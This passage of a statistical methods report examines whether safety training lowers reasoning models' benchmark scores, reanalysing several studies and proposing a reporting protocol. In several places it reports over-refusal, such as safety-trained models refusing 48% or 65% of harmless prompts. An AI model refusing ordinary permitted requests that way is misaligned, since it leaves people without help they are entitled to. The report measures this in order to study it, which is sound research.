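The z-scores also leave out variation between training runs, because Huang and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset. Scores in the Greek fine-tuning experiment described earlier varied by 7.7 points between seeds. Variation that large could explain the SafeChain losses, but not the DirectRefusal losses on GPQA and MATH-500.

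Huang and colleagues tested the other two models only on GPQA, and those results fit this pattern. After DirectRefusal training, DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model fell from 110 to 80 correct answers (z = 3.1), and LIMO-32B, which learned to reason from a small set of worked solutions, fell from 98 to 69 (z = 3.0). After SafeChain training, the DeepSeek model fell from 110 to 108 (z = 0.2). Huang and colleagues report this as a 1% degradation, but a difference of two questions is not evidence of a change. LIMO-32B may have lost some reasoning ability after SafeChain training, with 16 fewer correct answers (z = 1.6), but it did not become measurably safer, as its unsafe rate went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

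### The claim to have removed the tax

Sun and colleagues say that their method, SAVeR², effectively eliminates the safety tax. The table converts their percentages before and after training back into numbers of correct answers. No whole number of correct answers gives the reported score of 93.06%, so the table uses the nearest one, 465.

| Test | 1.5B model | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
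| AIME 2024 (30) | 9 to 10 | 17 to 17 | 20 to 21 |
| MATH-500 (500) | 399 to 389 | 464 to 465 | 470 to 466 |
| LiveCodeBench (166) | 22 to 23 | 66 to 56 | 83 to 85 |
| HumanEval (164) | 107 to 118 | 147 to 148 | 145 to 148 |

On AIME, the 14-billion-parameter model gained one problem. The 95% interval for its tax runs from −27 to 20 points, or from about −20 to 13 with the rule of thumb for paired scores, so the true result could be a large gain or a loss of several of the thirty problems. The 7-billion-parameter model's unchanged score is equally uninformative.

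The same model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.76 to 33.73, a loss of exactly ten problems. The z-score for this 6-point loss is only 1.1, or about 1.6 with the rule of thumb, and the 95% interval for the loss runs from −4 to 16 points. The result therefore does not establish whether the model became worse at coding.

MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, shows the clearest sign of a change. Scores fell by 1.4 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 3.1 for the 14-billion-parameter model, but rose by 1.8 for the model between them in size. The full DeepSeek-R1, which Sun and colleagues also trained, fell by 1.3. The paper does not report how many questions it used. If it used the whole test, which has more than 12,000 questions, these changes are about two to five standard errors, too large for chance to explain all of them. The three drops count against a claim that the tax is gone,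 but since one score rose, the changes may reflect differences between training runs or in how the models format their answers, and MMLU depends more on knowledge than on long reasoning.

The evidence for the method's key step, correcting safety updates that conflict with reasoning, is also weak. When Sun and colleagues left this step out, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 54 LiveCodeBench problems instead of 56, and 453 MATH-500 problems instead of about 465. The z-scores are 0.2 and 1.4. The step may work as the theory predicts, but these tests are too small to show it.

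Sun and colleagues also trained a version of the 7-billion-parameter model to refuse fewer harmless requests. It refused 22% of harmless prompts on average, compared with 48% for the version without this training. Judging by the matching safety scores, the mathematics and coding results belong to the version that refused 48%, so readers cannot tell whether the other version kept its reasoning ability.

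The study checked its safety judge, Llama Guard, on both the original and the trained model, which few others have done. The judge agreed with human labels on 89.3% of the original model's responses and 99.0% of the trained model's. People labeled all of the trained model's sampled responses safe, so the 99.0% agreement shows that the judge rarely raises false alarms, but not how often it would miss an unsafe response.

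### More answers and more models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether the harm from DirectRefusal depends on how researchers train on it. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and adds a correction to chosen weight matrices:

new matrix = W + (α/r)BA,

where W is the original matrix, B and A are two thin matrices learned in training, r is the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so training can change each matrix in only one direction. Earlier research had linked refusal to one or a few directions inside a model, so Xue and Mirzasoleiman expected a small correction to be enough.

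In their plots, LoRA made the models about as safe as ordinary fine-tuning did while keeping their reasoning scores near those of the originals. Some scores fell slightly, including the 8-billion-parameter model's on AIME and the 14-billion-parameter model's on coding, while some of the 7-billion-parameter model's scores rose. LoRA preserved reasoning better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data across all three models and in mathematics, science and coding, which is good evidence that the training method matters and not just the examples.

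Xue and Mirzasoleiman's finer comparisons are less secure. In the earlier worked example, eight answers to each of thirty problems give a minimum detectable tax of about 8.7 points, so a slight fall on AIME could be chance or a real loss. They also saved a checkpoint after every pass through the data, which gave LoRA ten checkpoints and ordinary fine-tuning five, and compared methods by their best combinations of safety and reasoning. In the worked example, picking the best of ten equally good checkpoints would inflate an AIME score by about 3.4 points, and picking the best of five would inflate it by about 2.5. Selection also weakens the finding that rank 1 beats higher ranks, which was clearest on AIME, their noisiest test.

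Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found a fault that can hide a safety tax in coding tests. The standard software began each answer with a sentence introducing a Python script. This made reasoning models write code immediately, without their usual thinking. It also made the fully fine-tuned models write code when they would otherwise often have refused. The original model therefore scored too low and the safety-trained model too high. The researchers removed the sentence and suspect it explains some odd coding scores in the SafeChain paper.

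*RealSafe-R1* also reports sampled scores. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 50.57 on AIME 2024, while the version of the same DeepSeek model trained on SafeChain scored 40.48. A score of 40.48 requires at least seven answers per problem, according to the granularity check. Even with the fewest possible answers per score, the 10-point gap would be nearly four times its sampling noise in the worked example. The RealSafe model's score is also about the same as the 50.4 that DeepSeek published for the original model, although those two scores come from different laboratories.

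Reasoning tests may not measure a large part of the safety tax. *RealSafe-R1* reports that its models refused more safe prompts as well as more unsafe ones. Sun and colleagues found that RealSafe-R1 refused an average of 65% of prompts across three harmless sets, compared with 2% for SafeChain.

Wang and colleagues took a different approach to reliability by testing more models. Each gave a single greedy answer per problem, which is a noisy measure for distilled models, but comparing five models shows whether a change repeats. The effect of STAR-1 training on GPQA was not consistent. The number of correct answers rose by 9 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell by 9, 6 and 11 for the next three, and rose by 10 for the largest. The 14-billion-parameter model's score fell by 5.6 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's rose by 5, so a reader who saw only one of these results could conclude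 that the training either lowers or raises GPQA scores, depending on the model.

The same paper retested SafeChain and found equally inconsistent results on AIME. After training on all 40,000 examples, the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from nine solved problems to four, while the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 14 to 15. In the original SafeChain study, also with greedy decoding, the 7-billion-parameter model had fallen from 12 to 10. The two studies' results differed even more for DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model before SafeChain training, which solved five problems in one greedy test and ten in the other.

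### Adding up small losses

Defenders of the safety tax can reply that small drops on many tests and models add up to evidence, even if any one drop may be noise. In principle they are right, because independent errors partly cancel when researchers combine results, whereas a real loss does not.

In the SafeChain results from Huang and colleagues, accuracy dropped in all five comparisons (three tests for s1.1-32B and one for each of the two other models). Across all five, the models answered 56 fewer of 1,124 questions correctly. The combined z-score is 2.8, which is much stronger evidence of a drop than any single comparison provides.

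The result depends on how researchers weight the tests. Huang and colleagues weighted the three tests equally for s1.1-32B, which gives an average loss of 7.1 points with a standard error of 4.5 and a z-score of 1.6. AIME contributes 84% of the variance of that average, because its 30 problems count as much as another test's 500. Weighting every problem equally gives a loss of 5.2 points with a standard error of 2.0 and a z-score of 2.7. Adding a very small test to an average that weights each test equally can therefore weaken the evidence.

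The choice of weights can turn an average loss into a gain. With every test weighted equally, the five STAR-1 models lost an average of 1.1 points. Weighting each test by its number of questions gives a gain of about 0.2 points instead, because MMLU-Pro has 93% of the questions and four of the five models improved on it. Both figures are valid, but the first gives mathematics and coding more influence, and the second mostly measures performance on MMLU-Pro. Researchers should choose the weights before they see the scores.

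The drops in the STAR-1 study are also inconsistent. Scores fell in 13 of its 25 comparisons between an original model and its trained version, rose in ten and stayed the same in two, which is close to what coin tosses would give. If we treat each of the five models' average change as one observation, the mean loss is 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 3.0. Because this interval is based on the spread between models, it includes some of the variation between training runs, which problem-level standard errors miss. The abstract's description of a marginal decrease is reasonable as a best estimate, but the data are also compatible with a small gain or a 3-point loss.

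Pooling is valid only if the comparisons are close to independent, or if the calculation allows for what they share. Sun and colleagues compared seven trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model with one original. All seven scored lower on LiveCodeBench, solving between 49 and 60 problems compared with the original's 66. If the comparisons were independent and each equally likely to go either way, the chance of all seven going the same way would be 1.6%. But they share one original score, and if all eight models were equally good, the original would have a 25% chance of scoring best or worst. The seven drops are therefore much weaker evidence than they look. Repeated runs of the original would be more informative than testing an eighth training method.

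The three models that Huang and colleagues tested all answered the same 198 GPQA questions, so pooling them reduces the noise in their answers but adds no new questions. If safety training makes all three refuse the same chemistry questions, the pooled loss is a better estimate for these 198 questions than for science questions in general. Three models are also a small sample from which to generalize. Treating their GPQA losses of 7.1, 1.0 and 8.1 points as three observations gives a mean of 5.4 points and a p-value of about 0.13.

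An average can also mislead when some models really improve and others really get worse. Cho and colleagues pooled six models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and found that the unsafe rate fell by 3.2 points (95% interval 2.3 to 4.1). Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions clearly raised the rate, by 24.8 points. They concluded that this kind of reinforcement learning maintains safety. But on the 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, the biggest of their five safety tests, the unsafe rate rose in four of the six models trained this way. The pooled fall came mainly from two versions of a mathematics model that had started out very unsafe.

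The 32-billion-parameter model's unsafe rate on those prompts rose from 9.9% to 15.7% (z = 3.9). The study's second judge also rated the model's responses as more harmful, with the score rising from 1.09 to 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer choosing that model would need the model's own result, not the average. A pooled safety tax should also be checked for differences between models. If those differences are larger than their standard errors can explain, the separate results are more informative than the mean.

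Pooling does not remove an error that affects every comparison. If a scoring program misses more answers from safety-trained models, each extra test repeats the error and raises the z-score. So although SafeChain's z-score of 2.8 makes chance an unlikely explanation, a scoring problem or a shift toward refusal could still explain part of the loss.

The same method can support a claim that there is no important tax. Across the first four tests in Sun and colleagues, the three models together solved 13 fewer problems on MATH-500 and seven fewer on LiveCodeBench after safety training, but two more on AIME and 15 more on HumanEval. The net loss is three of 2,580, or 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −1.5 to 1.8. This result would pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin if the researchers had set that margin in advance, and it supports their claim much better than any of the AIME scores.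 But it applies only to the average over these tests. MATH-500 makes up 58% of the problems, and the two larger models solved more than 92% of its problems before safety training, so a ceiling effect could hide a moderate loss.

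## What to report so that results can be compared

A paper should state how many answers the model gave per problem and its other evaluation settings, because readers can't be expected to infer the number of answers from a score's decimals, and settings vary too much between papers to guess. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the settings that developers used to score about twenty reasoning models on AIME 2024. The number of answers per problem ranged from 1 to 64, the temperature from 0 to 0.7, and the token limit from 3,000 to 32,768.

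### A protocol in working order

Researchers should begin by writing down whether their claim concerns one checkpoint or a training recipe, which score will decide it, and what equivalence margin they will use if they hope to show that there is no important tax. The paper should state the type of claim so that readers can tell whether one training run is enough evidence, and it should say when the researchers chose the margin so that readers can tell whether they fitted it to the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, calls this kind of advance plan best practice.

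The test should ideally have a few hundred problems, many of which the original model solves about half the time. Researchers can check the difficulty with a small pilot run and then discard the pilot answers. If the problems are too easy, harder versions can help. *VeRA* (2026) describes how to turn test problems into programs that generate new versions. On the second AIME 2024 paper, seven of 16 models scored at least 90%, and the top four were within 1.4 points. On harder versions, no model scored above 79%, and the top four were spread over 11.5 points. Researchers should still group versions of the same problem when they calculate standard errors.

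Models may also have memorized older problems. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-training methods, reports that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory. The safety-trained model retains what the original memorized, which could hide a tax if it recalls answers it can no longer work out. When *VeRA* replaced familiar problems with fresh versions, one model's score fell by 29 points, twice the average fall. If a paper doesn't list its problems and the original model's score on each, readers can't tell whether a small loss means that safety training did little harm or that the test was poor at detecting it.

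Researchers should fix the temperature, top-p, token limit and prompt template before scoring the test, and do any tuning on other problems. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of a test's items for tuning and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. On AIME, that would leave only six to nine problems for the final score, but researchers can tune on older contests instead. Readers need the temperature to tell a loss of ability from a change in the model's best setting, and the token limit to tell whether the test cut off many answers.

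The original and safety-trained models should run on the same hardware and software, with the same grader. *STEPS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, regraded the original model's answers with four graders and counted an answer as correct if any of them accepted it. The scores changed by at most 0.03 points. In a safety tax study, researchers should regrade the trained model's answers too. If a paper doesn't describe this setup, readers can't tell whether the model got worse or the grader rejected correct answers.

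Researchers should sample several answers to each problem, and more when the test is small. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), for example, used 32 answers per problem on AIME and four on MATH-500, for a total of 960 on each year's AIME and 2,000 on MATH-500. If a paper omits the number of answers per problem, readers can't estimate the sampling noise.

To measure safety, researchers should use the same temperature and have people label a random sample of responses from both models. These labels are needed even when the LLM judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that ran significance tests on uncorrected judge scores. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, false positives were most likely when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because a very consistent judge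 has little random error, so even a small bias looks significant. Readers need human labels for both models to tell whether the model's behavior changed or only the judge's errors did. They also need an over-refusal rate to tell whether the model learned to recognize harmful requests or to refuse more requests of every kind.

The analysis should compare the models problem by problem and report the signed difference with a paired confidence interval. Without that interval, readers can't tell whether a measured loss is real or noise, or whether a small difference reflects a small tax or a test too weak to detect a larger one.

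Finally, researchers should release a file with one row per answer, giving the problem, the model, the training run, the outcome and the number of tokens. Without this file, readers can't run their own paired test, correct for related problems or properly combine the results with those of other studies. Researchers can release the safety labels the same way, even if some responses are too harmful to publish.

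### Minimum and full reports

A minimum report should let readers judge whether a difference could be due to chance and whether two papers measured the same thing. A full report should also let them look for the cause of the difference and check the safety score.

| Item | Minimum report | Full report adds |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Checkpoint or recipe; equivalence margin for any claim of no tax | A dated plan written before scoring |
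| Problems | Names and sizes of the tests | The original model's score on each problem; a test with fresh problems |
| Settings | Temperature, top-p, token limit, template | A second comparison with each model at its own tuned settings |
| Setup | Software, hardware and grader | A null test and a second grader |
| Answers | Number per problem; shares truncated, unparsed and refused | Response lengths; several training runs for a recipe claim |
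| Safety | Prompts, judge, unsafe rate and over-refusal rate | A second judge; human labels for both models |
| Result | Signed difference with a paired 95% interval | Minimum detectable tax; equivalence test; correction for multiple comparisons |
| Data | Each model's score on every problem | All answers that are safe to publish, and the code |

Most of the minimum report requires no extra computing, because a normal evaluation already produces the information. The exception is the over-refusal rate, which requires generating a few hundred short responses. Readers can calculate the minimum detectable tax from a 95% interval, since it is about 1.4 times the distance from the estimate to either end.

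### A specimen result

This example uses invented numbers. Researchers train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model once on safety data. They make a checkpoint claim, using an equivalence margin of 3 points that they fixed in advance. They test the original and safety-trained models on 240 recent competition problems, with eight answers per problem, a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 32,768 tokens. They measure safety on 310 harmful prompts and over-refusal on 250 harmless ones, with one response per prompt.

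| Measure | Before | After | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of 1,920 | 998 (52.0%) | 922 (48.0%) | Tax of 4.0 points (0.8 to 7.1) |
| Wrong | 845 (44.0%) | 883 (46.0%) | +2.0 |
| Truncated | 58 (3.0%) | 38 (2.0%) | −1.0 |
| Unparsed | 19 (1.0%) | 38 (2.0%) | +1.0 |
| Refused | 0 | 39 (2.0%) | +2.0 |
| Average tokens per answer | 10,400 | 9,600 | −800 |
| Unsafe, judge A | 180 of 310 (58%) | 68 of 310 (22%) | −36 (−43 to −29) |
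| Unsafe, judge B | 146 of 310 (47%) | 47 of 310 (15%) | −32 (−39 to −25) |
| Unsafe, human labels | 59 of 100 | 20 of 100 | −39 (−51 to −27) |
| Harmless prompts refused | 5 of 250 (2%) | 23 of 250 (9%) | +7 (3 to 11) |

The minimum detectable tax is 4.5 points. The original model scores 51.4% when evaluated a second time, and the change from its first score is well within the 2.1 points that could be due to chance. With each model at its own tuned temperature, the tax is 3.5 points (0.4 to 6.6).

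The researchers can claim that this checkpoint solves fewer problems of this kind than the original, but not that the loss is within their margin, because the 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 6.6 points. Refusals account for up to 2 points of the 4-point loss. Both judges and the human labels show a large safety gain, although the model refuses more harmless requests. With only one training run, the researchers can't say how much the recipe usually reduces ability.

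### What it costs

If two models each answer thirty problems 64 times, researchers need 3,840 answers. At 10,000 tokens each, that is about 38 million tokens. If one GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second and rents for $2 an hour, the run takes about five hours and costs about $11. These are rough assumptions for a small model, and a 32-billion-parameter model would cost several times as much.

Researchers can get a more informative result from the same number of tokens by spreading the answers over more problems. The table, calculated for this report, uses the sampling noise from the earlier worked example. Its last column also assumes that the loss varies across problems as much as the gain did in Gkountouras and colleagues' experiment.

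| Design | Answers, both models | Tokens (millions) | Minimum detectable tax on these problems | Minimum detectable tax on similar problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 problems × 16 answers | 960 | 9.6 | 6.1 | 11.4 |
| 240 problems × 2 answers | 960 | 9.6 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| 30 problems × 64 answers | 3,840 | 38.4 | 3.1 | 10.1 |
| 240 problems × 8 answers | 3,840 | 38.4 | 3.1 | 4.6 |

When the claim is about similar problems in general, sampling two answers to each of 240 problems gives a smaller minimum detectable tax than sampling 64 answers to each of 30, with a quarter as many answers in total. This requires finding 240 suitable problems, for example by pooling several recent contests.

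Human labeling may cost more than the computing. At two minutes per response, one person needs nearly seven hours to label 100 responses from each of two models, and a second labeler doubles the total hours.

A laboratory that can afford to train and test a model can nearly always afford a minimum report, though a full report may be too expensive for small laboratories, especially if they are testing many recipes or large models. The International Network leaves open what evaluators with few resources should prioritize. If money is short, a laboratory should first test fewer recipes, then use fewer answers per problem on a larger test. It should still report the interval, because reporting uncertainty is more important when the test is weaker.

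A small study can still rule out a large loss. If researchers use 16 answers per problem on AIME and the trained model scores 1 point lower, they can't claim that there is no tax, but they can report a one-sided 95% upper limit of 4.6 points on the loss for those problems. This rules out a drop as large as the one Huang and colleagues saw after DirectRefusal training.

Five answers per problem can be enough for a valid confidence interval. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) used five answers to each AIME 2025 problem to estimate how twenty models would do over sixty attempts, including how often they would solve a problem at least once. All sixty of its 95% intervals contained the reference value from 80 answers, but they were 25 to 30 points wide on average. Estimating pass@1 doesn't require extrapolating to more attempts, and in the worked example, five answers per problem give an interval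 of about 5 points either way for one model's score on the same thirty problems.

To save money, researchers may collect answers in small batches and stop once the result is significant. With an ordinary test, this produces too many false positives, because each look at the data is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Kotawala describes a test that stays valid however often researchers look, but on MMLU-Pro it required about twice as many questions.

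### Where the recommendations differ

Published advice on how many answers to sample per problem varies partly because the goals differ. Hochlehnert and colleagues ask for at least ten runs on small tests and used three on larger ones, while *The Markovian Thinker* recommends at least 64 answers per problem. Miller gives no fixed number and advises sampling until the noise from the answers is small compared with the variation between problems. In the worked example, ten answers per problem meet Miller's condition for a single model's score. For comparing models on the same problems, 64 is a better choice because much of the variation between problems cancels.

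The advice on confidence intervals conflicts more directly. Miller uses the normal approximation and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for most tests. Bowyer and colleagues reject the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred problems, and Arawjo warns against the bootstrap for those with fewer than 100. *STEPS* uses bootstrap intervals on AIME, which has only 30 problems. Its interval for the original model's AIME 2024 score of 76.3 runs from 62.5 to 87.9, and the researchers sensibly avoid drawing conclusions from AIME differences alone. Kotawala found that a paired bootstrap test worked well in simulations with 500 problems, but those simulations don't show whether it works on a test as small as AIME.

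The choice of interval method may matter little for the average difference between two models on thirty problems if neither model scores near 0 or 100%. Replacing 1.96 with 2.05, the value from Student's t-distribution for thirty differences, makes the usual interval about 4% wider. When each model gives one answer per problem, the exact McNemar test is safer. For an individual model's score near 100%, a Wilson or Bayesian interval is better.

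Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the settings for each model, whereas the International Network says the choice depends on the goal. Evaluators may need different prompts and settings for different models to learn what each model can do, but they should hold both constant to learn how a particular prompt performs. A safety tax study can address both goals by reporting results under both shared and tuned settings, as the specimen does.

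*One Symptom, Three Levers* also recommends reporting pass@k (success in any of k attempts), because an average can hide a loss of variety in a model's answers. Pass@k is a useful extra measure, but Xu and colleagues' repeated evaluations showed that it is too noisy on AIME to be the main one.

*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to testing language models in software engineering, requires an effect size as well as the difference, interval, test, p-value and significance level. For paired results it recommends the rank-biserial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares the changes in one direction with those in the other. This can mislead in a safety tax study because the usual form ignores unchanged problems, so a model that lost two of thirty problems and gained none would get the most extreme value. The loss in percentage points is easier to interpret. Kotawala's checklist is more useful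 here because it adds the minimum detectable difference, the resolution ratio and the results for each problem.

### Software

Free software now does most of these calculations. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library, released in July 2026, that reads a table with one row per answer or imports results from the lm-evaluation-harness and HELM frameworks. Its main function compares two models and returns the difference, a bootstrap interval and a p-value. Users can choose a permutation test, a bootstrap test or McNemar's test, and the library uses the exact version of McNemar's test when fewer than 25 problems changed. Other functions correct for multiple comparisons, handle related items and estimate how many problems a study needs.

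Researchers who sample several answers per problem should average the scores for each problem before using evalci's comparison function, so that the test does not count each answer as a separate problem. Evalci's planning function can overestimate how many questions are needed, because its basic formula treats the two models' results as independent. On 40 real comparisons, Kotawala found that this kind of formula typically gave about twice as many questions as a paired test needs. The evalci paper describes no equivalence test, but researchers can check whether the confidence interval lies within their equivalence margin. Using a 95% interval instead of the usual 90% makes this check slightly stricter.

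Arawjo's library, evalstats, is designed for tests with fewer than 100 items. It chooses an interval and a test to suit the data, and can correct a judge's scores using human labels. One example has 80 items per model and 25 human labels. The library reports no statistics if there are fewer than 15 items, or fewer than 15 human labels when it corrects a judge. Arawjo advises against using a judge if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is below 0.2, and considers the correction worthwhile at 0.4 or above.

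Kotawala's llm-power is the most useful of the three for planning, because it calculates the required number of problems from the paired differences. It accepts right-or-wrong results as well as scores averaged over several answers. None of these tools can detect a missed answer, a low token limit or a badly chosen temperature, so researchers still need to read a sample of the responses.

### Standards and conference rules

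Official guidance now covers much of this protocol, but it is mostly voluntary. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It describes its practices as preliminary, and one of its three parts covers analysis and reporting. The International Network's July guide builds on this draft and recommends repeated trials, a calculation of the number of items needed, judge validation, full logs and a measure of uncertainty, but it omits refusal testing and the interpretation of results, both of which a safety tax study needs.

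*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a second NIST report, warns that common analyses can confuse different meanings of performance or misstate the uncertainty. It tests generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that can estimate each problem's difficulty as well as each AI model's accuracy. In simulations and in tests of 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks, NIST found that this approach measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression. The difficulty estimates could also help researchers find problems of medium difficulty.

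Conference rules are less demanding. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), which cover one track of the machine-learning conference, require code for papers whose main contribution is a reusable tool, but only encourage it for analyses. Reviewers must assess whether a proposed evaluation method is statistically sound. However, a paper presenting a new safety training method would more likely go to the main track, which these guidelines don't cover.

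NeurIPS authors also complete a checklist, but under the guidelines, a "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection. In an undated copy of the conference's *paper information checklist*, the amount of computation required is an acceptable reason for omitting error bars. That reason is weak for a safety tax study, because researchers can calculate a paired interval from answers they already have. Sun and colleagues' paper shows that a "yes" on the checklist doesn't guarantee adequate reporting either.
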